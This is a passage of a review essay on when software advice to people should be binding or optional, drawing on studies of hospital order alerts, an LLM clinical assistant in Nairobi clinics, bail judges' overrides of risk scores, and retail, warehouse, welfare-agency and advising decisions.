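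The computer used a crude model of the task that sorted all pages into 20 topics and the possible keywords into 20 groups, with probabilities estimated from 200,000 random clicks. When it played alone, it chose the best group and clicked a random word from it. Some people played without help. Others saw highlighted words from an option set with an allowed loss of 10%, but could click on any word.

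| Target word | Computer alone | People alone | People with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 pages | 1.94 pages | 2.63 pages |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 |

Hints increased the number of pages by 36%, 15% and 20% for the first three words. For "animal", the increase was 8% and could easily be chance. The computer was also much worse than people at finding pages about animals, so its hints could not help as much. The researchers had planned seven target words but did not collect enough data for the other three.

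Unlike in the wildfire game, people and the computer were about equally good here. The computer had statistics on which topics lead to which, while people knew what the words meant. A combination should do well at this sort of task. It is less clear that the option set was responsible, because no group saw only the words from the single best keyword group. People might have done just as well with a narrower recommendation.

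A tip can leave even more freedom than a highlighted word. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) ran randomised experiments in which people managed a virtual kitchen. Their software looks for good practices in records of earlier play and turns them into short tips. In a real kitchen, such a tip might be to start the slowest dish first. It resembles a rule recommendation because it applies to many decisions and leaves the person to work out the details.

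The tips significantly improved people's performance compared with advice chosen in simpler ways. Bastani and colleagues found that participants combined the tips with their own experience and discovered strategies that the tips did not contain. Software that names every step would give people less opportunity to do this. Measuring whether people follow each piece of advice would miss this benefit, because some of the improvement came from strategies that nobody had recommended.

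### Whether people understand rules

A short tip is easy to read, but rules can be harder. The evidence comes from studies of declarative models, which consist of the same kinds of rules as rule recommendations. *Evaluating Perceived Usefulness and Ease of Use of CMMN and DCR* (2021), a comparison of two declarative languages, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 students understood imperative models, such as flowcharts, better than declarative ones.

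In *Making Sense of Declarative Process Models*, Haisjackl, Zugal and colleagues (2015) studied the mistakes people make when reading such models. They gave participants declarative models of real processes and asked them to describe each process. Participants tended to describe a sequence of steps, although the models contained only conditions.

A doctor who made the same mistake with advice could lose the freedom that the rule was meant to give her. She might read "surgery must eventually follow diagnosis" as a sequence and think that surgery is the next step. For the hip patient with a chest infection, that would turn a safe rule into the same bad advice as "deliver the anaesthesia". A rule that an X-ray must come before a cast could similarly be misread to mean that every patient who has an X-ray needs a cast.

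Part of the problem may be the diagrams. Declarative diagrams share some graphical elements with flowcharts but give them different meanings, which caused considerable trouble for the analysts interpreting them. *Investigating Differences between Graphical and Textual Declarative Process Models* (2015) tested whether a text-only notation would avoid the confusion and concluded that text alone does not seem to be the right solution.

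This is a reason to be cautious about Donadello and colleagues' proposal to translate their recommendations into ordinary sentences. But the text in that experiment described a whole process, whereas a recommendation might contain two or three rules about one patient. A sentence such as "operate at some point, but not while she is taking amoxicillin" is probably much easier to understand than a page of constraints.

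Some evidence is more favourable to rules. *Evaluating Perceived Usefulness and Ease of Use of CMMN and DCR* cites research in which participants coped with the constraints they were given, and a study of nine participants in which grouping rules into a hierarchy could make them easier to understand. Barbaro and colleagues summarise the research as showing that neither type of model is always better, because they suit different comprehension tasks. For instance, a flowchart should make it easier to find the next step, while a rule should make it easier to check whether a particular step is forbidden.

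These experiments measured how well people understand models, but misunderstanding a model does not always lead to a bad decision. To measure the harm from misunderstandings, researchers would have to give some people rules and others next steps for the same cases, then compare the outcomes. They would also have to check whether people who broke a rule did so intentionally.

### What online participants do not know

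The people in the experiments that favour restriction had little information that the software lacked. In the photograph experiment, the participants and the classifier looked at the same distorted image. In the wildfire game, the AI could see the whole board. Hullman and colleagues argue that if a person has no extra information, fully automating the task should produce the best decisions. They cite a long line of research in which statistical models outperformed human judgement on average under such conditions.

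The argument changes if the person has information that the model lacks, as a doctor may after speaking to the patient. A model whose probabilities are accurate on average can then mislead her about this patient. In terms of the earlier inequality, she would more often find the correct answer when it is missing from the list, and less often choose an answer outside the list when the correct one is on it. A lenient list could then be better than a strict one, even with high coverage.

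Doctors do not always have such knowledge, and they may overestimate its value. An organisation would need to compare their decisions with the model's on cases where the outcome later showed whether each was right. Hullman and colleagues say that methods for finding out whether experts have useful extra information have only recently begun to appear.

The participants also had little at stake, as in many studies of automation bias, although the best 10% of wildfire players earned double the usual £9 an hour. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recommend further experiments with experts such as doctors, but note that these would be expensive. Their experiment, which involved no experts, cost £7,150.

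The photograph experiment and Cresswell and colleagues' trial also counted every mistake equally, so confusing a cat with a dog counted as much as confusing a bicycle with an oven. In medicine, treating a melanoma as psoriasis is far worse than the reverse. A doctor who often orders unnecessary cancer tests would score badly on accuracy, though she might be making the best decision for her patients. A strict list could raise the number of correct diagnoses and still do harm if it led doctors to misdiagnose the dangerous cases.

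The lists were also tested under favourable conditions, because the calibration and test photographs came from the same source. A hospital might calibrate its software on one group of patients and then start treating another, or replace its scanner. The share of lists containing the correct diagnosis could then fall from 95% to 80% before anyone noticed. Doctors required to choose from the list could be right at most 80% of the time, even if they could see when the correct diagnosis was missing.

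## Hospital trials: alerts that block and alerts that can be dismissed

Hospitals offer evidence from professionals treating real patients. For years, the systems clinicians use to order drugs and tests have included both binding and advisory alerts, which block some orders and only warn about others.

### How an order alert works

When a clinician enters an order, the software checks it against the patient's record, which may include other drugs, allergies and test results. If the order breaks a rule, such as "do not combine these two drugs", the software shows an alert. This happens for 6% to 8% of orders, according to AMIA's *Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems* (2020), a summary of a review by Emily Powers and colleagues.

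Besides soft and hard stops, hospitals use passive alerts and nearly hard stops. The four differ in what the clinician must do to proceed with the order despite the alert.

| Alert | What going ahead requires |
|---|---|
| Passive alert | Nothing. The information appears without interrupting the work. |
| Soft stop | Acknowledging the alert or entering a reason. |
| Nearly hard stop | Certifying, by a deliberately inconvenient route, that the order is necessary. |
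| Hard stop | An override from someone else, such as a pharmacist. Some hard stops allow no override. |

*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, describes soft stops as usually needing only an acknowledgement, not a reason.

### The warfarin trial

Brian Strom and colleagues tested a nearly hard-stop alert in two Philadelphia hospitals, meant to keep clinicians from giving a patient both warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. The combination can cause severe bleeding (AHRQ PSNet, *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, 2016). Many drug interaction alerts concern theoretical risks, but Strom told Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, that this was one of the very few interactions "that have been shown to matter".

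If a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together, the system displayed a pop-up with the message that it could not process the order. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes two ways around this. The clinician could record that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weakened immune systems. Otherwise, the clinician had to phone the pharmacist instead of using the computer.

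The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, to the new alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist called anyone who had ordered both drugs. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Desired response | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
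| Drug reordered | 83 | 128 |

The alert therefore changed prescribing far more than the phone calls did. But four patients in the blocked group waited too long for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The ethics board ended the trial after six months, about a month early.

The same board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to the control group's patients would be unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that someone monitored patients for harm, and this monitoring later gave it grounds to stop the trial. Accounts differ on how serious the delays were. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients came to harm, while HealthExec quotes Strom as saying that the intervention "later caused harm".

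If the clinicians with the nearly hard stop had responded like the control group, about 26 of their 194 responses would have been the desired one. The block therefore changed about 85 more orders and caused four dangerous delays, or one for every 21 additional orders changed. The benefit could outweigh the harm if many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled, but we cannot tell how many would have from a count of orders.

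The measure is also biased towards blocking. If a clinician gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed, that counted as a success. If a pharmacist in the control group phoned after half an hour and persuaded the doctor to cancel the order, that may have counted as a failure because the ten-minute window had passed.

Exceptions to the rule were not especially rare. Penn Medicine says the hospitals went back to pharmacists' phone calls, and that about 300 patients a year still receive both drugs. The combination is sometimes the right treatment, for instance for patients with HIV. The designers had built one such exception into the alert, but a list written in advance is unlikely to cover every patient.

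### The same hospitals with a dismissible alert

Strom's group began another trial in the same month, also at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) studied orders that combined warfarin with NSAIDs, a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. Half of the 1,963 clinicians got the passive alert that came with the commercial software. According to the registry entry on Veeva, the others got an alert they could override only after pausing to enter a reason.

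Requiring a reason had no measurable effect. Clinicians gave the desired response to 25% of the alerts that required one (114 of 464) and to 28% of the passive alerts (154 of 560). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high when a reason was required, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 2.16, so the result is compatible with either a modest benefit or a doubling of the odds.

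The trials suggest that making clinicians type a reason is a poor substitute for a block, since typing a reason takes a few seconds and doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider. The difference between 57% and 25% doesn't measure the effect of blocking, because the trials involved different drugs and their control groups behaved differently.

### What other studies of hard stops found

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. Of the 15 studies that measured how staff delivered care, 11 found an improvement, according to TechTarget. Some also found better results for patients, including fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer blood clots after injuries.

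Only four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, on orders to renew physical restraints, both kinds of alert did better than no alert, but neither did better than the other. One of the four studies found that a hard stop saved more money than a soft stop by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. None compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm, so the review shows that hard stops are better at changing what clinicians do, but not that they are safer.

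Clinicians also worked around hard stops. In one hospital, doctors could not complete a note template without stating the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy, so they avoided the template, and documentation did not improve. In another study, researchers suspected staff of entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. When a pain assessment was compulsory, many clinicians clicked through it by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records.

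This kind of workaround is worse than dismissing a soft stop, which leaves a record of the doctor's disagreement. Entering a false value to escape a hard stop makes the record wrong, and any software later trained on it will learn from the error. Hospitals where staff accepted hard stops had usually involved those staff in the design and responded quickly to complaints. One study suggested that its hard stops were popular because there were so few of them. AHRQ PSNet's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds in the acute care setting* similarly summarises advice to include physicians and pharmacists in decisions about which orders to block.

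One of the most successful hard stops required an action instead of forbidding one. It made doctors screen patients for hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver, before ordering chemotherapy. Chemotherapy can reactivate the virus, so some patients need protective drugs first. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US government's healthcare quality agency, reports that with the hard stop, screening rose from 40.2% to 99.3% and use of the protective drugs from 39.2% to 95.8%, and there were fewer severe flare-ups of liver disease. The study was not a randomised trial, but the change in screening is too large to be chance.

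In declarative models, this is a binding precedence rule, which means the test must come before the chemotherapy. The doctor can still choose any chemotherapy, or none. She has little reason to resist, because a blood test satisfies the rule and would leave hardly any patient worse off.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people see so many irrelevant alerts that they start to dismiss all of them, including the important ones. Hard stops are partly a response to it, since users can't dismiss them out of habit, but blocking too often creates resentment. AHRQ lists interruptive and hard-stop alerts among the contributors to burnout, although it rates the evidence on burnout as very weak.

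AHRQ cites a review of 17 studies in which between 8% and 83% of alerts were clinically relevant, with most results between 20% and 40%. If 30 of every 100 alerts are relevant, a clinician could correctly override 70, but one who overrides 90 must have dismissed at least 20 relevant alerts. Hospitals have reported override rates below 70% and above 90%.

Across studies, reviewers who examined individual overrides judged 29% to 100% of them appropriate. The share varied widely by type of alert.

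| Alert about | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| A drug allergy | 63–100% |
| A dose | 44–89% |
| A patient's kidney function | 27–88% |
| A drug unsuitable for older patients | 14–57% |
| An interaction between drugs | 0–95% |

A hospital that turned all its allergy alerts into hard stops would mostly block sound decisions. Interaction alerts vary so much that a hospital would have to check each rule separately. Overrides can still do harm, and the studies AHRQ cites found more drug-related injuries after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones.

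The reasons clinicians enter for overriding alerts show why counting overrides is a crude measure. A common one is that the patient has already taken the drug without trouble, which the software may not have on record. Others are that the benefits outweigh the risk or that there is no reasonable alternative. Some clinicians write that they will monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended, so the system records an override even though they have taken the advice. But a clinician in a hurry may pick whichever reason is quickest to enter.

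Reducing the number of alerts may help more than making each one harder to dismiss. AHRQ describes a comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that made fuller use of the patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and was better at catching real problems. In two other studies, hospitals cut back allergy alerts for penicillin-type antibiotics, and allergic reactions did not rise significantly.

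### An AI assistant in Nairobi

Conventional alerts apply fixed rules to a few items in the record, but a language model can read the whole note and comment on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of such a system at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

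The first version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version runs in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, it sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the best. GPT-4o returns its answer as a colour.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
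|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | Nothing, but can open the comment |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | Read and acknowledge it |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can leave everything as it was without giving a reason, so red is a soft stop. Much of the design work went into avoiding alert fatigue. Early versions showed red for every gap in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold but kept red for missing vital signs such as temperature. Timing also mattered, because when the feedback came only as the patient left for the pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the treatment and was embarrassed to change it.

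Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians from January to April 2025, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. According to the published figures, treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% with it. However, these results come from ratings of written records, and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance.

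In the first month, the tool had much less effect. Treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, which could easily be chance. Both groups left 35% to 40% of visits "in red", meaning the last alert on some part of the visit was still red. (The software logged alerts for clinicians without the tool but hid them.) Penda then had respected colleagues coach the users, and told each clinician how their rate of visits left in red compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

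The alerts remained just as easy to dismiss, but a clinician who knows that a manager counts the red alerts she leaves unresolved is less free to ignore them. An organisation can therefore press its staff to follow software that is only advisory. Coaching does not explain the whole change, because Penda also made the software faster and improved its instructions to the model in the first month. Clinicians with the tool also learned from it. The share of their visits with a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it did not fall among clinicians without it.

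### Whether patients got better

In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 40% of patients answered the call.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger test of patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients with the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference was not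 statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the alerts. Rare benefits are especially hard to detect. A Nairobi clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in outcomes as rare as hospitalisation or death would take more than 100,000 patients.

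In the same trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians, who were free to ignore the alerts, followed 19.5% of them fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases. These must include at least half of the cases where clinicians partly followed the advice, because all the other cases add up to only 42.7%. Penda did not add incentives or enforcement during this trial, which may partly explain why so much good advice went unused.

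Making Penda's red alerts binding would be risky, because the panel judged 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, and about 35% of visits had a red alert on the first check even after clinicians had learned from the tool. At those rates, binding alerts would push clinicians towards unsuitable care in roughly 15 visits a day. In the earlier study, the physicians found a meaningful diagnostic error in only 46% of visits where the clinician left the diagnosis in red. In the other 54%, a block would have held up a diagnosis that the physicians considered acceptable.

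Failing to act on an alert can also be disastrous. In the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened in the first weeks, when alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A block might have saved the child, but it too would have had to appear on the screen.

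Neither Kenyan study required any group of clinicians to follow the advice. Nor did *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a Nigerian evaluation in which health workers drafted a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then choose whether to revise it. The evidence for or against binding AI advice in medicine therefore comes mainly from the older drug alerts.

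### When blocking is worth it

A simple calculation shows what to look for. Let p be the share of alerts that are right, meaning that the order really should not go ahead. Let H be the average harm from such an order, and D the average harm from holding up an order that was justified. If clinicians would ignore a dismissible alert and a block would hold up every order, then blocking is better when

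p × H > (1 − p) × D.

If 30% of alerts are right, blocking is better only when a wrong order does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a delay. If 95% are right, blocking is better even when a delay does almost 19 times as much harm as a wrong order. A block is harder to justify where clinicians already act on dismissible alerts, because it would prevent fewer additional wrong orders. Penda's clinicians acted on such alerts more often after coaching.

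Blocking therefore makes sense when the harm is severe, exceptions are rare and clinicians can get past the block quickly when a patient is an exception. The hepatitis B rule meets all three conditions, and clinicians can get past it by doing the test. The warfarin alert concerned a severe harm, but exceptions were fairly common, and clinicians did not get past the block in time for four patients. Phoning a pharmacist is quick only if someone also answers at night.

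This suggests that an AI assistant should block on only a few narrow conditions and leave the rest of its advice optional, such as a suggestion that another treatment plan would be better. In a clinic like Penda's, missing vital signs would be a good reason to block, because staff can measure them in a minute or two and almost every patient needs them.

Hospitals can estimate p before they block any orders. Penda's software logged alerts for its control group without showing them, and a hospital could similarly log when a proposed hard stop would have triggered, without enforcing it, for a few months. Pharmacists could then review the orders it would have blocked and count how many the patients needed.

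## Workplaces, courts and public agencies: what happens when people may override

In the hospital studies, reviewers usually judged an override by reading the patient's record. Economists who study courts and businesses have tried the harder task of working out what would have happened if the person had followed the software.

### Bail judges and a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 such cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Under the law there, judges should release most defendants while keeping misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) low.

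The city's software adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions, then gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for each kind of misconduct. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases. It recommends release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

The software's next-step recommendation is advisory, and judges can override it for any reason. They did so in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants the software would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained.

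Judges also see facts that the software does not use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant is homeless, and any warning from a court officer about mental illness or a threat to a witness. They usually decide from this written report before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes.

A strict judge will see little misconduct simply because she releases few people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the software had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

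### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The software would also have released 80, including ten she kept in jail. Nobody knows whether those ten would have come back to court, because they were never released.

The selection problem is that researchers have outcomes only for the defendants a judge chose to release. They can't simply estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants with the same scores, because a judge may have seen a good reason to release those people and hold the others.

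The result depends on what the detained defendants would have done if released, which is unknown. The share of judges who did worse than the software is zero if all of those defendants would have committed misconduct, and 98% if none would have.

Angelova and colleagues get around this by using the judges' rotating shifts, which assign people arrested at the same time and place to judges almost at random. Among defendants with scores below some cutoff, one judge might release 75%, another 85% and another 98%. Since the judges see similar defendants, the misconduct rate among those released by the 98% judge must be close to what it would be if everyone in the group were released.

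The researchers fitted a line through all 62 judges' rates and read off its value at 100%. They repeated this for a range of cutoffs to get the software's misconduct rate at each release rate from just under 70% to 100%.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the software at the judges' own release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the software when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

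The 90% figure changes little under other assumptions. It was at least 87% when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the worst outcomes beyond that. It was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. A more sophisticated algorithm outperformed 95% of judges.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. This estimate is shakier, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. It assumes that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if the judges released everyone. The judges actually released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. For the overall rate to be 14.7%, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Another way of making the estimate gives an overall rate of 13.5%,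 which would put the detained group at about 2%. Judges are unlikely to have detained people who were so much safer than those they released, so noise probably explains part of this result.

The study compares judges who have the software with the software alone, so it does not show whether the judges would have done better or worse without it.

### What the better judges did differently

Each judge handled about 600 cases on average, too few to measure any one judge's skill reliably, so Angelova and colleagues compared two groups. They classed judges as low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the software, and the rest as high-skill. Some high-skill judges may therefore have been slightly worse than the software. Even so, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the software's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above. Judges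 who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, so the difference was not just luck.

The two groups overrode the software about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. They did not differ detectably in experience, gender, race or political party. Police work was the only background that mattered. Former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

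To see whether the judges' extra information helped, the researchers trained a separate program to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the software. High-skill judges did better than the program that imitated them, and low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The extra information therefore seems to have helped the high-skill judges and hurt the low-skill ones.

The groups also set different conditions for release. The table compares defendants with the same risk score.

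| Condition | High-skill judges compared with low-skill judges |
|---|---|
| Money bail | 9.9 points less often |
| Drug or alcohol conditions | 9.3 points more often |
| No contact with the victim | 7.2 points more often |
| Supervision before trial | 12.8 points more often |

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group gave more weight than the low-skill group to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, and less weight to race.

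Low-skill judges also became less likely to release defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone out on release was accused of a serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the drop reaching about 12 points two shifts after the hearing. High-skill judges showed no such drop. The extra detentions fell mainly on people whom the software rated low-risk, and misconduct did not measurably decline.

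Some of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better choices about whom to release. The method assumes that a defendant is equally likely to commit misconduct whichever judge releases them. But if drug treatment keeps people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she releases the same people as her colleagues. Her discretion would still be valuable, but for setting release conditions, on which the software offers little advice.

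### Merchants and warehouse packers

A company can address the selection problem with an experiment, because it controls which decisions go ahead. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override the software's stocking recommendations.

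On average, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But the merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. This is probably because the software has little sales history to learn from when a part is new, while a merchant may know which cars it fits and how many of them are on the road. For an old part, years of sales figures are probably a better guide than a merchant's judgment.

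*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar pattern in forecasts at a large retailer. Managers who overrode the model selectively could improve forecasts when there was little past data or conditions were uncertain, but they could make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from others in the business or had the wrong incentives.

This suggests that a retailer could allow overrides for new products and restrict them for old ones. That would be easier than deciding which merchants to trust, because the company can pool all merchants' decisions to learn how overrides turn out for each type of product. The bail researchers had hundreds of decisions per judge and still could not reliably identify the good judges.

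Alibaba's warehouse software leaves less to judgement, telling packers which items to put in which box and in what order. Packers depart from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slows them down on average. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) distinguish two reasons why they do so. Sometimes the packer knows something that leads to a better solution, for example that a soft item can be squashed into a corner. At other times the prescribed arrangement is too fiddly, and the packer can't or won't follow it exactly.

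Sun and colleagues changed the advice but still let packers override it. Their new software predicts which packages a packer is likely to move to a larger box, then adjusts the instructions for those packages. In a field experiment, they randomly assigned orders to the new software or the old. Among the packages the new software targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

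This fits Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's argument that the best advice depends on what people will do with it. However, the new instructions probably lead packers to use more cardboard and lorry space. Under the old software, packers did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages. If the new instructions simply allow more room, some of those packages will now travel in a bigger box than they need.

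### Good predictions and an ineffective email

The unsuccessful live test that Kubrak and colleagues cite took place at UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits. Each month, UWV finds that it has overpaid about 4% of its roughly 300,000 recipients, mainly because they misreport what they earn alongside their benefits. The form asks for "social security wages", which match neither gross pay nor take-home pay.

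In *What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations?*, Dees, de Leoni and colleagues (2019) describe how the agency tried to prevent these mistakes. They trained a program on the records of 73,153 past recipients to predict who would be overpaid. The program only estimated the risk, so people had to decide what to do about it.

Over three sessions, 15 employees and two managers considered helping recipients with the form, having staff check it, or asking former employers for information sooner. They chose to help recipients because in their experience this reduced mistakes, and they did it by email to keep costs down.

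The test covered 86,850 recipients at the Amsterdam branch. The program assessed 35,812 of them, and the rest formed a control group. The agency emailed the 6,747 assessed recipients whose estimated risk was above 80%. Overpayments affected 3.8% of the assessed group and 4.0% of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The predictions were reasonably good, so Dees and colleagues blame the email. The tenth of recipients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 19% of all overpayments, nearly twice the 10% expected from a random tenth.

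Only 4,065 people opened the email, and only 294 clicked on a link for more information. Of those who clicked, 10.9% were then overpaid, compared with 6.2% of those who only opened the email. The people who clicked probably had the most difficult forms, so the difference doesn't show that the links caused mistakes. Three quarters of them had other income to report, and half had been overpaid before.

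The experiment may also have been unable to detect a useful effect, because the main comparison includes everyone in the group with the program, and more than four in five of them received no email. If the difference of 0.2 percentage points were real, it would mean about 70 fewer overpayments, roughly a fifth of what the people who opened the email would otherwise have had. That would be a good result for an email. Dees and colleagues could have made a more sensitive comparison by running the program on the control group too, without sending emails, and then comparing only the high-risk people in each group. Penda's software did something similar when it logged hidden alerts.

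Some staff remained confident in their own judgement. One said that recipients make almost no mistakes once someone has talked them through the form. That may be true, but the experiment did not include phone calls. Dees and colleagues recommend checking past records before choosing an intervention. Those records could also mislead, because staff presumably call the people with the hardest forms, who would make more mistakes anyway.

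### College advisers

A college adviser can learn things in conversation that no student database contains. In Georgia State University's part of a randomised trial, 520 students received intensive advising, supported by software that flagged students at risk, and 517 received the usual advising. After six years, the intensive group's graduation rate was 7% higher. Georgia State was the only one of the trial's 11 institutions with significant benefits.

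The trial tested the whole programme, so it does not show how much the advisers' judgement contributed. It also has no override rate, because the software flagged students and the advisers decided how to respond. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of that judgement in the advisers' logs. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of intervention they used, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling.

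The researchers compared students whose records looked alike. If advisers had relied only on those records, and the interventions had no effect, students who got an intervention should do about as well afterwards as similar students who didn't. A difference in later grades or enrolment could mean that the adviser knew something that wasn't in the records.

Five kinds of intervention showed such a difference. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". The advisers' notes fit this reading, since they mention money problems, personal circumstances and career plans.

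Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that the test is only a first filter. An intervention that helps everyone would pass it even if advisers gave it out at random. Useless help would also pass if advisers gave it to students they could tell were struggling. The researchers prove that observational records alone can't establish this kind of expertise. Among 20 tests at the 5% level, about one would also pass by chance. The researchers did not have the risk scores that advisers saw at the time, so some of what looks like an adviser's insight could have come from the software.

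A trial could settle the question by having software assign the interventions for some students and advisers choose them for others. If advisers have useful knowledge, their students should do better.

### Scores that people ignore and recommendations that they follow

Admissions officers at one selective US university see a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The score predicts the applicant's chance of admission, based on past decisions, and officers can use it however they like. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested how much the score influenced them.

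Researchers built two models with similar overall accuracy from slightly different past data. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. Showing the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores differed substantially.

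Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers treated the score as one input among many, so arbitrary differences between models did not affect who got in. But the result would look the same if officers barely looked at the score. They would then avoid its errors but also gain nothing from it. The experiment had no group without scores, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether officers decided better or worse than the models, because there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit.

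Bail judges in Kentucky responded much more strongly to software. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone may expect less blame for a later crime if the software recommended release.

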